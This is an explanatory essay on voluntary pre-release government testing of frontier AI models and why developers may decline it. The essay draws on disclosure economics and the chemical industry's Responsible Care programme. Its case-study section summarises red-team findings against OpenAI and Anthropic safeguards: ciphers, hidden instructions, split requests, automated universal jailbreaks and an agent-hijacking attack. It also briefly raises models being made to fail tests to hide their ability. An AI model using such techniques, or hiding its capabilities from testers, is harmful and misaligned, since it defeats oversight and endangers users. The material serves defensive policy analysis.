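# Adverse selection in voluntary government testing of frontier AI models before release

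## Government tests before release and the agreements behind them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that develop them are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and a group of companies in China. Since 2023 the British and American governments have run specialist teams that examine some of these models before release, mainly to see whether a model could help hackers or people trying to make biological or chemical weapons. This is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it to customers or the public.

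Governments test AI models before release under voluntary access agreements with developers. The testing body in Britain is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and in the United States it is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which changed its name in autumn 2026. Neither body has a general power to make a developer hand over a model.

### What the testers do

Testers want to know what a model can do and, separately, how well the developer's protections stop people from misusing it. A model may know a great deal about pathogens but refuse to discuss them, and that refusal prevents misuse only to the extent that it is hard to get around.

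UK AISI starts with the cheapest methods of measuring capability. According to its first-year essay *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, these are sets of questions in a risky field, and a second AI model marks the answers against an expert's grading guide. In agent evaluations, testers connect the model to software tools and give it a task of many steps, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must break into a practice computer system and find a hidden piece of text. In expert red teaming, specialists play the adversary and interact with the model directly, either working through a fixed criminal scenario or pursuing an open goal. The slowest method is the human uplift study, which compares how people perform a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

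The institute planned to run its tests in stages. A light, automated round takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If it finds a worrying gain in capability, a standard round with manual work follows and takes another week or two. A large jump in capability calls for full red teaming, which can last several weeks. This time is a drawback of taking part for a developer whose rivals are about to release.

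Developers protect a model with several layers of safeguards. They train it to refuse certain requests, add classifiers (smaller AI programs that screen its inputs and outputs), and monitor accounts so they can ban abusers. Testers attack these layers with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

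Much of this testing requires the developer's cooperation. Testers often need a "helpful-only" version of the model, from which the developer has removed the refusals, to see the model's full ability and to attack each layer of safeguards separately. CAISI frequently receives models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Without an agreement, a government tester can use a released product as any customer can, but cannot get the helpful-only version or a model the company has not released. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download their parameters and run them. Testers need no permission, but by then the release cannot be undone.

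Even with full access, a test does not show that a model is safe. UK AISI considered the science too young for its evaluations to serve as certification. Testers may not find everything a model can do, and a determined user with more time may succeed later. The institute was also concerned that someone might manipulate future systems to fail particular tests, which would hide their real ability. It chose models likely to match or beat the best existing systems, using the computing power used in training as one guide, and accepted that this could miss other dangerous models.

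### The British institute

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and built it from the earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gives its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. On 14 February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute.

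The taxpayer-funded AI Security Institute puts its budget at £66 million a financial year and its technical staff at more than 100, with backgrounds in industry, universities and nonprofit groups. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament in October 2026 that government could not rely solely on the companies to assess the risks of their own technology. The institute still relies on those companies for the models, however. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it depends on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this.

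The following day, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached the same view of the law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They noted that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. They listed the lack of statutory powers over model access as one of ten gaps in the British framework.

The government has so far declined to fill that gap. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing in December 2026, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported. He argued that if Britain acted alone, it might lose access to technology that other countries develop. Ministers had proposed a narrower step in October, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but accounts of its reach differ. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly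 seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the purpose as learning how AI-enabled cyber incidents occur and stopping them from recurring, with detailed rules to come later. If the second account is right, the amendment would do little to get models tested before release.

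### The American center

The US testing body began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The British institute also dropped "safety" from its name that year, and CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* described the changes as a symbol of shifting priorities, though testing continued. By November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely reason is a September order in which President Donald Trump told federal departments to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Most documents about the tests still use the name CAISI.

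ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The same report found that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that the administration had asked its officials to report informally to the White House. To make up for some of the expertise it cannot afford, the center can bring in evaluators from across government, and its agreements allow for work in classified settings, where staff can use secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, though NIST did not say how many took place before release.

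The US center's legal position resembles that of its British counterpart. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists "voluntary agreements" with developers among the center's tasks. A June 2026 executive order added a classified assessment of models' hacking ability, but participation in that is also voluntary, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains.

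### What a developer gets in return

Governments pay the testers, while the developer supplies the model, confidential information and its engineers' time. In return, the developer learns about its model's weaknesses. When the American institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, NIST said it planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with the British institute. Government testers also know things about hostile states and weapons that a company's own staff may not.

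Testing can also improve a developer's reputation. The developer can report the test in its system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, risks and tests, and customers may trust an independent check more than the company's word. But the developer gets no certificate of safety, and it gets less public credit when the testing body publishes nothing, as has lately been the case in the United States. A developer that already thinks highly of its own safety team may decide that the benefits don't justify taking part.

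### One test, from access to repair

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of flaws that the two institutes had found in its products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the clearer sequence of events. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in two unreleased products, the model GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for a user.

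OpenAI first gave the British team prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only versions of its models and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could read the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for abuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that the team could test one part at a time.

The team then looked for universal jailbreaks. When it found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard and the team attacked again, with meetings about once a week. This continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The team filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some about gaps in the product's configuration that could let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI responded by making engineering changes, correcting how it enforced its policies,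 and training its classifiers further.

By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. A universal attack on the full system now required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings along the way that OpenAI would probably have caught and banned a real attacker. The testers had privileges no outsider would have, so the number of reports reflects how thoroughly they searched more than how exposed ordinary users were.

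CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent followed a different order. Its staff used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the product itself after release. They found two new security flaws that they at first thought were not exploitable, but an attack combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents succeeded about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where that user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. This case shows that an agreement covering testing before release can produce its most important finding after the product is public.

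Anthropic worked with both institutes on its Constitutional Classifiers, the screening programs that guard its Claude models against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers before the company deployed models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and kept testing afterwards. Anthropic gave them protected and unprotected versions of the models, documents on the design of the safeguards, and the classifiers' scores as the testers attacked.

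Anthropic published five examples of the flaws but no total. Testers got past early classifiers with hidden instructions, disguised harmful requests with ciphers, and broke forbidden material into harmless-looking pieces. They built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak until it became a universal one. Another universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges from the usual detection methods. Anthropic redesigned its safeguard architecture in response, because a patch for that one attack would not have stopped similar ones.

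Nearly all of this detail comes from the companies, which chose what to publish. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the British testers had deep access, and NIST credits the work with concrete security improvements, but both refer readers to the company posts for the findings. There is strong evidence that government testers find serious flaws that developers have missed. This evidence cannot show how often developers leave reported flaws unfixed, and it provides little information about companies that never let the testers in.

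### Who stays away

Adverse selection is the tendency of a voluntary scheme to attract or lose the wrong participants because they know things about themselves that the people running it do not. In the standard example, an insurer charges everyone the same price. People who know they are ill have the most reason to buy and healthy people have the most reason to leave, so the insurer ends up with costlier customers than it planned for. In AI testing, the developer knows its model far better than any government does before the test begins. A developer that expects an embarrassing result has a reason to stay away, but so does one that is confident its model is safe and expects to learn nothing, and the two look the same to outsiders.

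The unilateralist's curse is that when any one of several actors can take a step alone, the step happens too often, because the most optimistic actor decides. Suppose five developers could each release a model with a dangerous ability, and release would do more harm than good. If each independently has a one in ten chance of wrongly judging its model safe, the chance that at least one releases is about 41 percent, even if all five are honest and careful. The developer with the lowest estimate of the danger determines whether any release happens, and it is also the least likely to see a need for an outside test.

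A decliner is a developer that does not submit a given model for testing, for whatever reason. The same company may submit one model and withhold the next. Declining affects coverage, which is the share of developers, releases or risk that the tests reach. These shares can differ widely, and voluntary testing may miss the releases that most need it. If four of five developers submit every model and the fifth makes the one release that helps someone build a weapon, the tests cover 80 percent of developers but none of the risk that mattered. Developers may also use a model inside the company before or without public release, which is called internal deployment, so a model can be in use before any test tied to its launch.

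## Who can be expected to decline a voluntary test

When a developer declines a test, outsiders often see only that it did not submit the model. There are three main explanations. The developer may suspect that the model is dangerous and want to conceal this. It may be so confident in the model that it expects to learn nothing from a test. Or it may decline for a reason unrelated to safety, such as that testing costs too much, that it distrusts the tester, or that someone with power over it has told it not to take part.

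How much risk the tests miss depends on why developers decline. If they have something to hide, the untested models are more dangerous than the tested ones, and the developers know it. If they are overconfident, the untested models are more dangerous than the developers believe. If their reasons are unrelated to risk, the untested models should be about as dangerous as the tested ones.

### Concealment

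*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which the owner knows from driving a car whether it is good or a "lemon", but the buyer can't tell. Good cars and lemons therefore sell for the same price. The owner of a good car can't get what it is worth and tends to keep it, so most of the cars on sale are lemons.

A calculation by Akerlof shows that trade can stop altogether. Suppose that the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every sale could then benefit both sides. But at a price p (up to 2), owners offer only the cars worth p or less to them, which have an average quality of p/2. A buyer values the average car on offer at three-quarters of p, which is less than the price, and refuses. The same happens at every price, so nobody sells a car.

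According to an insurance textbook that Akerlof cites, adverse selection is possible whenever customers can choose whether to buy, how much to buy and whether to continue. Under voluntary access agreements, developers can likewise choose whether to sign, which models to submit and when to end the arrangement.

Customers and governments are in the buyer's position when they decide how far to trust a model that nobody outside the company has examined. If they trust all such models equally, a developer that spent heavily on safety gets no more trust than one that did not. A test could solve this problem by giving the careful developer a way to show that it deserves more trust.

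Theory predicts that sellers who can prove their quality will all do so. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent about the number but may not lie. A rational buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said there were at least three. For the same reason, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even as a monopolist with no rival to expose the silence.

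Economists call this result unraveling. Kevin Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will assume that a silent student has about 2.9, the average of the rest. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by disclosing. That lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45, so those above 2.45 disclose too, and the process continues until only the worst students have nothing to gain from disclosure.

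Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, extended the idea to "games of persuasion", in which an interested party chooses which data to show a decision-maker. One of his examples was a regulated firm facing its regulator. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect that the firm is withholding information, the regulator's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that the information is very unfavorable. The firm's best response is to disclose everything.

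Applied to AI, this reasoning implies that testing need not be compulsory. The developer with the safest model takes the test to set itself apart, then the developer with the next safest does the same, and so on, until refusing the test reveals that a developer has the most dangerous model. Governments would be able to test almost every developer's models without a law.

The result, however, depends on Grossman's strong assumptions that disclosure is free and that anyone can check it at no cost. Testing a frontier model takes staff and time, and neither testing body certifies models as safe. When disclosure has a cost, some sellers rationally stay silent. Smith presents a model from Verrecchia (1983) in which a firm discloses only if its quality reaches a threshold T, where T minus the cost of disclosure equals the average quality of firms below T. Suppose that proving a grade costs a student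 the equivalent of 0.3 grade points. The threshold is then 2.6, and the 30 percent of students below it stay silent. Employers correctly assign these students their average of 2.3. If the cost reaches one point, nobody discloses.

The silent students in this example are still worse than the others on average, but they include some with 2.59 and others with 2.0, and employers can no longer tell them apart. Similarly, when a test is costly, it is reasonable to be somewhat suspicious of a developer that declines it, but not to conclude that it has the worst model.

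Unraveling also fails when the audience does not know whether any evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts whose release would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. In the version of his answer that Smith teaches, some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can pass as uninformed. If half the students in the earlier example never received a grade, graded students below about 2.83, who make up about 41 percent of those with grades, do better by pretending to be ungraded. The more ungraded students there are, the more of the graded students can do this.

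An AI developer that reports no government test may never have received a request, may have refused one, or may have taken the test and disliked the result. Customers can rarely tell which is true, because developers decide most of what the public learns about the tests.

People also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers, who then acted. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld closely followed their beliefs about what receivers would do, and those beliefs were accurate on average. But many receivers were not skeptical enough of undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback.

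In the grade example, students with low grades benefit from withholding them if employers are even slightly too trusting. If employers assume that a student who withholds a grade has a 2.5, every student below 2.5 will withhold theirs, although the true average of that group is 2.25. Employers then overrate this quarter of the class by an average of 0.25 points. AI customers are unlikely to get much feedback that would correct a similar mistake, because they seldom find out what a test of an untested model would have shown.

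The concealment motive therefore implies that decliners are worse than participants, but not that every developer with bad news will stay silent. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, and suggests that some want a reputation for candor or fear lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic fit this pattern, since both chose to publish flaws that government testers had found.

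### Overconfidence

A developer can also make a dangerous release in good faith. The earlier example of the unilateralist's curse assumed that each developer had a one in ten chance of misjudging its model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, calculate such a chance from how harmful the action is and how much people's judgments of it vary.

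In their model, each of N actors can take an action whose true value to society is V. Nobody knows V. Each actor's estimate equals V plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above 0. When V is negative, an actor goes wrong only if its error is larger than −V. If F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x, then the chance that a given actor goes wrong is

p = 1 − F(−V)

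and the chance that at least one of the N actors goes wrong is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose six developers could each release an AI model with a true value of −1. Each estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer wrongly approves the release if its error exceeds 1, which has a probability of 0.159. All six judge correctly with probability 0.841⁶ = 0.355, so at least one makes the harmful release with probability 0.645. That probability would be 0.159 with one developer and about 0.5 with four.

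Adding more people makes the average of their estimates more accurate, but it also pushes the highest estimate, which determines the outcome, further above the truth. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with auctions, which have the same structure. The winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

If five of the six developers take a test that reveals the true value and heed the result, none of those five releases, so only the sixth can make the mistake. If the sixth is chosen at random, the risk falls by about three-quarters, from 0.645 to 0.159. But if the sixth is always the most optimistic developer, the risk stays at 0.645, because a harmful release happens only when the highest of the six estimates is above 0, and testing the other five does not change that estimate. The tests reach 83 percent of developers in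 both cases.

Even in the bad case, the tests reduce the number of releases. Without them, an average of 0.95 developers would make the harmful release, and several might do so at once, whereas at most one does with them. This could matter for a model that runs on the company's own servers, where the company can later add safeguards or withdraw it, but it matters much less for an open-weight model.

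These numbers assume that the harm is the same whichever developer releases its model, that the test is perfect, and that developers that take it obey the result. They also assume that the decliner learns nothing from the other five results, although in this example a warning from any of them would be enough to stop it. Finally, they assume that the decliner is either a random developer or always the most optimistic one. If the most optimistic developer declined half the time and a random developer the other half, the risk would be 0.40.

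The least realistic assumption is that developers' errors are independent. Developers use similar training methods and many of the same public benchmarks, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. The table gives the chance of a harmful release when their errors are correlated. A correlation of 0.5 means that half the variance in each developer's error comes from a source they all share.

| Correlation of errors | Nobody takes the test | Five test, a random developer declines | Five test, the most optimistic declines |
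|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.645 | 0.159 | 0.645 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.159 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 |

Correlated errors weaken the curse because six developers with similar errors behave more like one. They also mean that testing reduces risk less when a randomly chosen developer declines. If the errors are identical, testing the other five doesn't lower the risk at all unless the sixth learns the result, since it was going to make the same mistake as the others.

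Shared errors also undermine the remedies that rely on asking other developers. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that developers could share information, decide by majority vote, or each demand a higher estimate before acting. If their errors were independent, a majority of the six developers would wrongly approve the release only 0.7 percent of the time. But if all six underestimate the same danger, none will vote against release, and only evidence from outside the group can correct them.

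The remedy that needs no communication is a higher threshold for acting. Each actor asks what the action is worth if everyone else has judged it harmful, because its own decision only matters in that case. Under the paper's assumptions, the best threshold rises from 0 for a single actor to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. In the example with a true value of −1, a threshold of 1 reduces the risk that at least one of four developers acts from about 0.5 to 0.09. A developer that reasoned this way would become less confident in its own judgment if it found that its rivals were holding back a similar model, and would have more reason to want a test.

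The model assumes that everyone acts for the common good, so it leaves out commercial pressure, which makes a harmful release more likely. If each of the six developers also counts a private gain of 1 from releasing, each makes the harmful release with probability 0.5, and at least one does so with probability 0.98. A company that expects to profit from a release can therefore reach the wrong decision through a smaller error.

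One objection is that people who defied the consensus brought about much of what we now regard as progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have improved history, and an online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, starts from this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than the failures, and that the curse may have usefully offset other pressures against acting alone in past societies. The case for such an offset is weak for AI companies, which have strong commercial reasons to release. The objection also has more force against giving rivals a veto than against testing, because a developer that takes a test can still disagree with everyone else, and with better evidence.

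### Does confidence lead a developer to decline?

The calculation with the most optimistic developer assumed that this developer would be the one to decline. Whether a confident developer would actually decline depends on what it would gain from the test.

Let q be the developer's own estimate of the probability that its model is dangerous, L the loss it would suffer from releasing a dangerous model, and c the cost of testing. Without a test it expects to lose q×L. If a test would reveal the danger in time and the developer would act on the result, the test saves that amount. The developer therefore takes the test if

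q × L > c

With L = 100 and c = 5, a developer that sees a 10 percent chance of danger expects to save 10 by testing, so it takes the test. A developer that sees a 2 percent chance expects to save only 2, so it declines. The dividing line is 5 percent, so developers who are confident that their models are safe do decline.

Passing a test can also improve a company's reputation. If this gain is worth r, the developer receives it with probability 1 − q, and the condition becomes

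q × L + (1 − q) × r > c

With r = 4, the developer with the 2 percent estimate gains 2 from safety and 3.92 from reputation. The total of 5.92 exceeds the cost of 5, so it takes the test. The estimate above which developers take the test falls to about 1 percent. Once the reputational gain equals the cost, even a developer that is almost certain its model is safe has a reason to take part.

Developers who are confident of passing can be expected to decline a voluntary test when testing is burdensome and passing earns them little. Both conditions can apply to the existing schemes, where full red teaming can take weeks and a developer may get little public credit for passing.

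A developer with an accurate view of the danger might also decline, because L is only the company's own loss and a disaster would fall mostly on other people. Suppose a disaster would cost society 100 but the company only 20. A developer that sees a 10 percent chance of danger expects to save just 2 by testing, which is less than the test's cost of 5. It declines, although society would benefit from the test. The company would take the test only if it saw a danger above 25 percent. The expected saving is half as large if the test would catch only half the dangers, or if the company's own staff would have found half of them anyway.

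A developer's confidence that its model is safe is sometimes justified. If every developer estimated its model's risk accurately, those that declined would have the safest models, and leaving those models untested would do little harm. The harm comes from developers that underestimate the risk. Among several developers with similar models, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to have underestimated it.

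So far the developer has been willing to act on a bad result. Concealment looks different in the same framework, because the company intends to release whatever the test finds. The test can no longer save it the loss L. It gains r if the model passes and suffers some penalty f if it fails, such as bad publicity or pressure from the government. It takes the test only if

(1 − q) × r − q × f > c

Suppose passing is worth 10, failing costs 30, and testing still costs 5. A developer that sees a 2 percent chance that its model is dangerous expects a benefit of 9.2 and takes the test. A more worried developer that sees a 20 percent chance expects a benefit of 2, which is less than the cost of testing, so it now declines.

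The direction of adverse selection thus depends on whether developers would change their plans after a bad result. If they would, the ones most worried about their models have the most reason to take the test, and otherwise those same developers have the most reason to avoid it.

### Cost, distrust and orders from outside

Some developers may decline for reasons unrelated to how safe their model is. A small company may have no engineers to spare. Another may reasonably worry that testers will leak its methods, because thorough testing requires so much access.

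Companies often keep information from outsiders for commercial reasons. Smith points to firms that redact contracts in their securities filings and to managers who refuse to give amounts, locations or dates on calls with investors. How rivals would react matters most. A firm has every reason to announce an advantage that others cannot copy, because the news may discourage competitors, but it prefers to stay quiet about an attractive market, because that news may draw them in. A finding that a new training method greatly improves a model's ability could also draw in rivals if it reached them.

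Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that the risk of lawsuits over hidden bad news also makes companies less likely to disclose good news. If people expect a company to reveal bad news for fear of being sued, they can take its silence as a good sign, and a company with good news has less reason to pay to prove it. If developers faced that legal risk, their silence about testing would be much weaker evidence of danger than Grossman's apple seller example implies.

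A developer might also distrust the government that does the testing, especially a foreign one, or suspect that officials will use the results for political purposes. Finally, a parent company, a court or the developer's home government could forbid it to share a model.

Honest disagreement about the scheme is enough to make a developer decline. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one actor can spoil something that needs everyone, as is the case with universal testing. Suppose universal testing has a true value of +1, six developers judge its value with the same independent errors as before, and each takes part only if its estimate is above 0. The chance that at least one refuses is again 0.645. A government that wants every developer to volunteer should therefore expect a refusal even if the scheme is good and everyone means well.

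If these reasons have nothing to do with safety, the decliner is like a randomly chosen developer, and the risk in the six-developer example falls to 0.159. This is the best case for voluntary testing, and it may be too optimistic. A developer that has no time for an outside test may have had no time for its own tests either. A company that plans to release open weights may dislike delays, and nobody can recall open weights after release. So even when developers decline for innocent reasons, the untested models can be more dangerous than average.

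### Evidence that would separate the accounts

A developer's stated reason for declining a test is weak evidence of its real reason. A company that is hiding something, one that is overconfident and one that cannot spare the staff could all say that their own tests were sufficient.

Later tests of the same model give better evidence of why a developer declined, particularly when investigators can compare the results with what the developer knew before release. If outsiders find a serious danger in a released model, and internal documents or former employees show that the company had already seen it, concealment is the likely explanation. If the company's own assessment was sincere but wrong, overconfidence is more likely. If many models withheld from voluntary testing turn out to be no worse than the tested ones, their developers probably declined for reasons that had little to do with safety.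 Outsiders can test open-weight models most easily, because the safeguards on other products may hide a danger.

The comparison needs several models, because a single model may turn out safe or dangerous by chance, whether or not the decision to skip testing was sound.

Timing can also help show whether a company is hiding something. A company that agrees to a test and withdraws after seeing its own worrying results looks as if it is hiding them, unlike one that never joined or that left on the day an outside order took effect. The choice of models is also informative. A company with something to hide would probably submit the models it expects to pass and hold back the others, whereas one following an outside order would probably stop all the tests the order covers, whatever it thinks of each model, and resume them when the order ends.

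A developer's choice of testers is evidence of why it declined a test. If it refuses one government but gives another government or a private evaluator the same access, it probably distrusts the first government or was ordered to refuse. If it cites an order from one government but also turns down every other qualified tester, its refusals need a further explanation. Motives can be mixed, and a company with something to hide may welcome an order that gives it an excuse.

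Governments could learn more about why developers decline by changing the terms of the tests. Faster and cheaper tests should bring back developers that were short of time, and also some of the confident ones. Public credit for passing should appeal most to developers that expect to pass. A promise to keep bad results secret lowers the penalty for failing, so it should attract developers with something to hide and make little difference to those that expect to pass. If a developer returns when the testing body changes or an order ends, the problem was the tester or the order. The chemical industry's voluntary safety program, Responsible Care, has run long enough for researchers to compare the companies that joined with those that stayed out.

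## Responsible Care: a voluntary safety programme with measured results

In 1984 a chemical release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies that had nothing to do with the disaster also lost value on the stock market (Lenox 2003, *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*). Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant could tell one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little for its reputation on its own.

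The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (later the American Chemistry Council), responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care. The association's members, about 180 companies in the late 1990s, produced most of the industry's output. Members had to adopt the program, but companies did not have to join the association.

Members promised to follow ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning, worker safety, pollution, and dealings with suppliers and customers. They specified what a company should have in place but not how much it could pollute. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could satisfy it by using less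 paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year. Its chief executive signed the report, but no outsider had to check it. At first, only a consultant saw individual companies' results, and added them up for the whole membership, according to Nash in *Industry Codes of Practice*. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had a policy of removing companies that persistently ignored the program. It says it has never expelled one, although some reportedly resigned under pressure to improve.

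### Who joined, and whether they improved

King and Lenox tested two opposing predictions. If companies learned from each other and felt pressure from their peers, members should have improved faster than non-members. But membership also gave companies some legal protection, because a company sued after an accident could cite it as evidence of accepted practice. Companies with poor records had the most use for that protection, and without outside checks they could get it while changing very little.

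King and Lenox needed a measure of performance that did not come from the programme itself, so they used plants' emissions reports to the Environmental Protection Agency. US law requires plants that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals to file these reports every year, whether or not their owners belong to any association. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

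King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the size of spill that triggers emergency rules. That size is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated the normal emissions for a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level, so a company did not score badly just because it was large or made a product that is dirty to manufacture. A firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

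Firms were more likely to be members if they polluted more than their peers, operated in dirtier branches of the industry, were larger, concentrated on chemicals, or had names that business students recognized. The estimates imply that a firm that was average in all these respects had about a 3 percent chance of being a member in 1990. The chance was about 5 percent for an otherwise average firm whose emissions were one standard deviation above the norm for its size and branch, and about 9 percent for one in branches one standard deviation dirtier than average. Membership thus depended more on how hazardous a company's business was than on how much the company polluted relative to its peers.

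Members then improved more slowly than non-members. Compared with the late 1980s, the annual rate at which non-members cut toxicity-weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rate rose by about 2 points. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the whole period, so a member could truthfully report progress that the programme had not caused.

The evidence that members did worse than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

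### What the threat of expulsion changed

Lenox and Jennifer Nash next asked whether a program's rules affect who joins it. Their 2003 study covered four trade-association programs and more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox, dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one program, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programs that avoided attracting dirtier firms had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Lenox thinks expulsion is probably the reason, but four programs in different industries differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

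Nash describes how the National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and deliver chemicals, enforced its own code. The association started the code in 1991 and suspended several companies that missed the first deadline for assessing themselves. All of them later complied and returned. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. In 1998 it voted to require on-site audits, and it expelled nine more companies for refusing them.

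All twelve companies lost their places because they refused a check, not because they had failed one. By April 2000 the auditors had completed more than 120 visits and told only three companies to correct their systems and undergo another audit. Requiring a real inspection removed more members than the inspections' findings did. This is what would happen if weak companies avoided inspection, but some of the nine may have objected only to the cost or the intrusion.

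The distributors had a commercial reason to accept stricter rules. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check the companies that handled their products, and distributors were tired of a separate audit for each supplier. A single outside audit saved them trouble and helped them keep the manufacturers' business.

### Later studies

Companies that choose to join a program may differ from the rest in ways researchers cannot see. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by predicting a plant's membership partly from conditions at its owner's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs the company less, so it is more likely to join and bring its Louisiana plant into the program. The pressure in New Jersey gives the company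 no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another.

Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, the two economists estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the program. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 percent a year at the time. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used somewhat fewer plants and found no significant effect on average, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution. In the earlier version, correcting for who had joined shrank the gap between members and non-members, which suggests that firms that found it harder to cut pollution were more likely to join.

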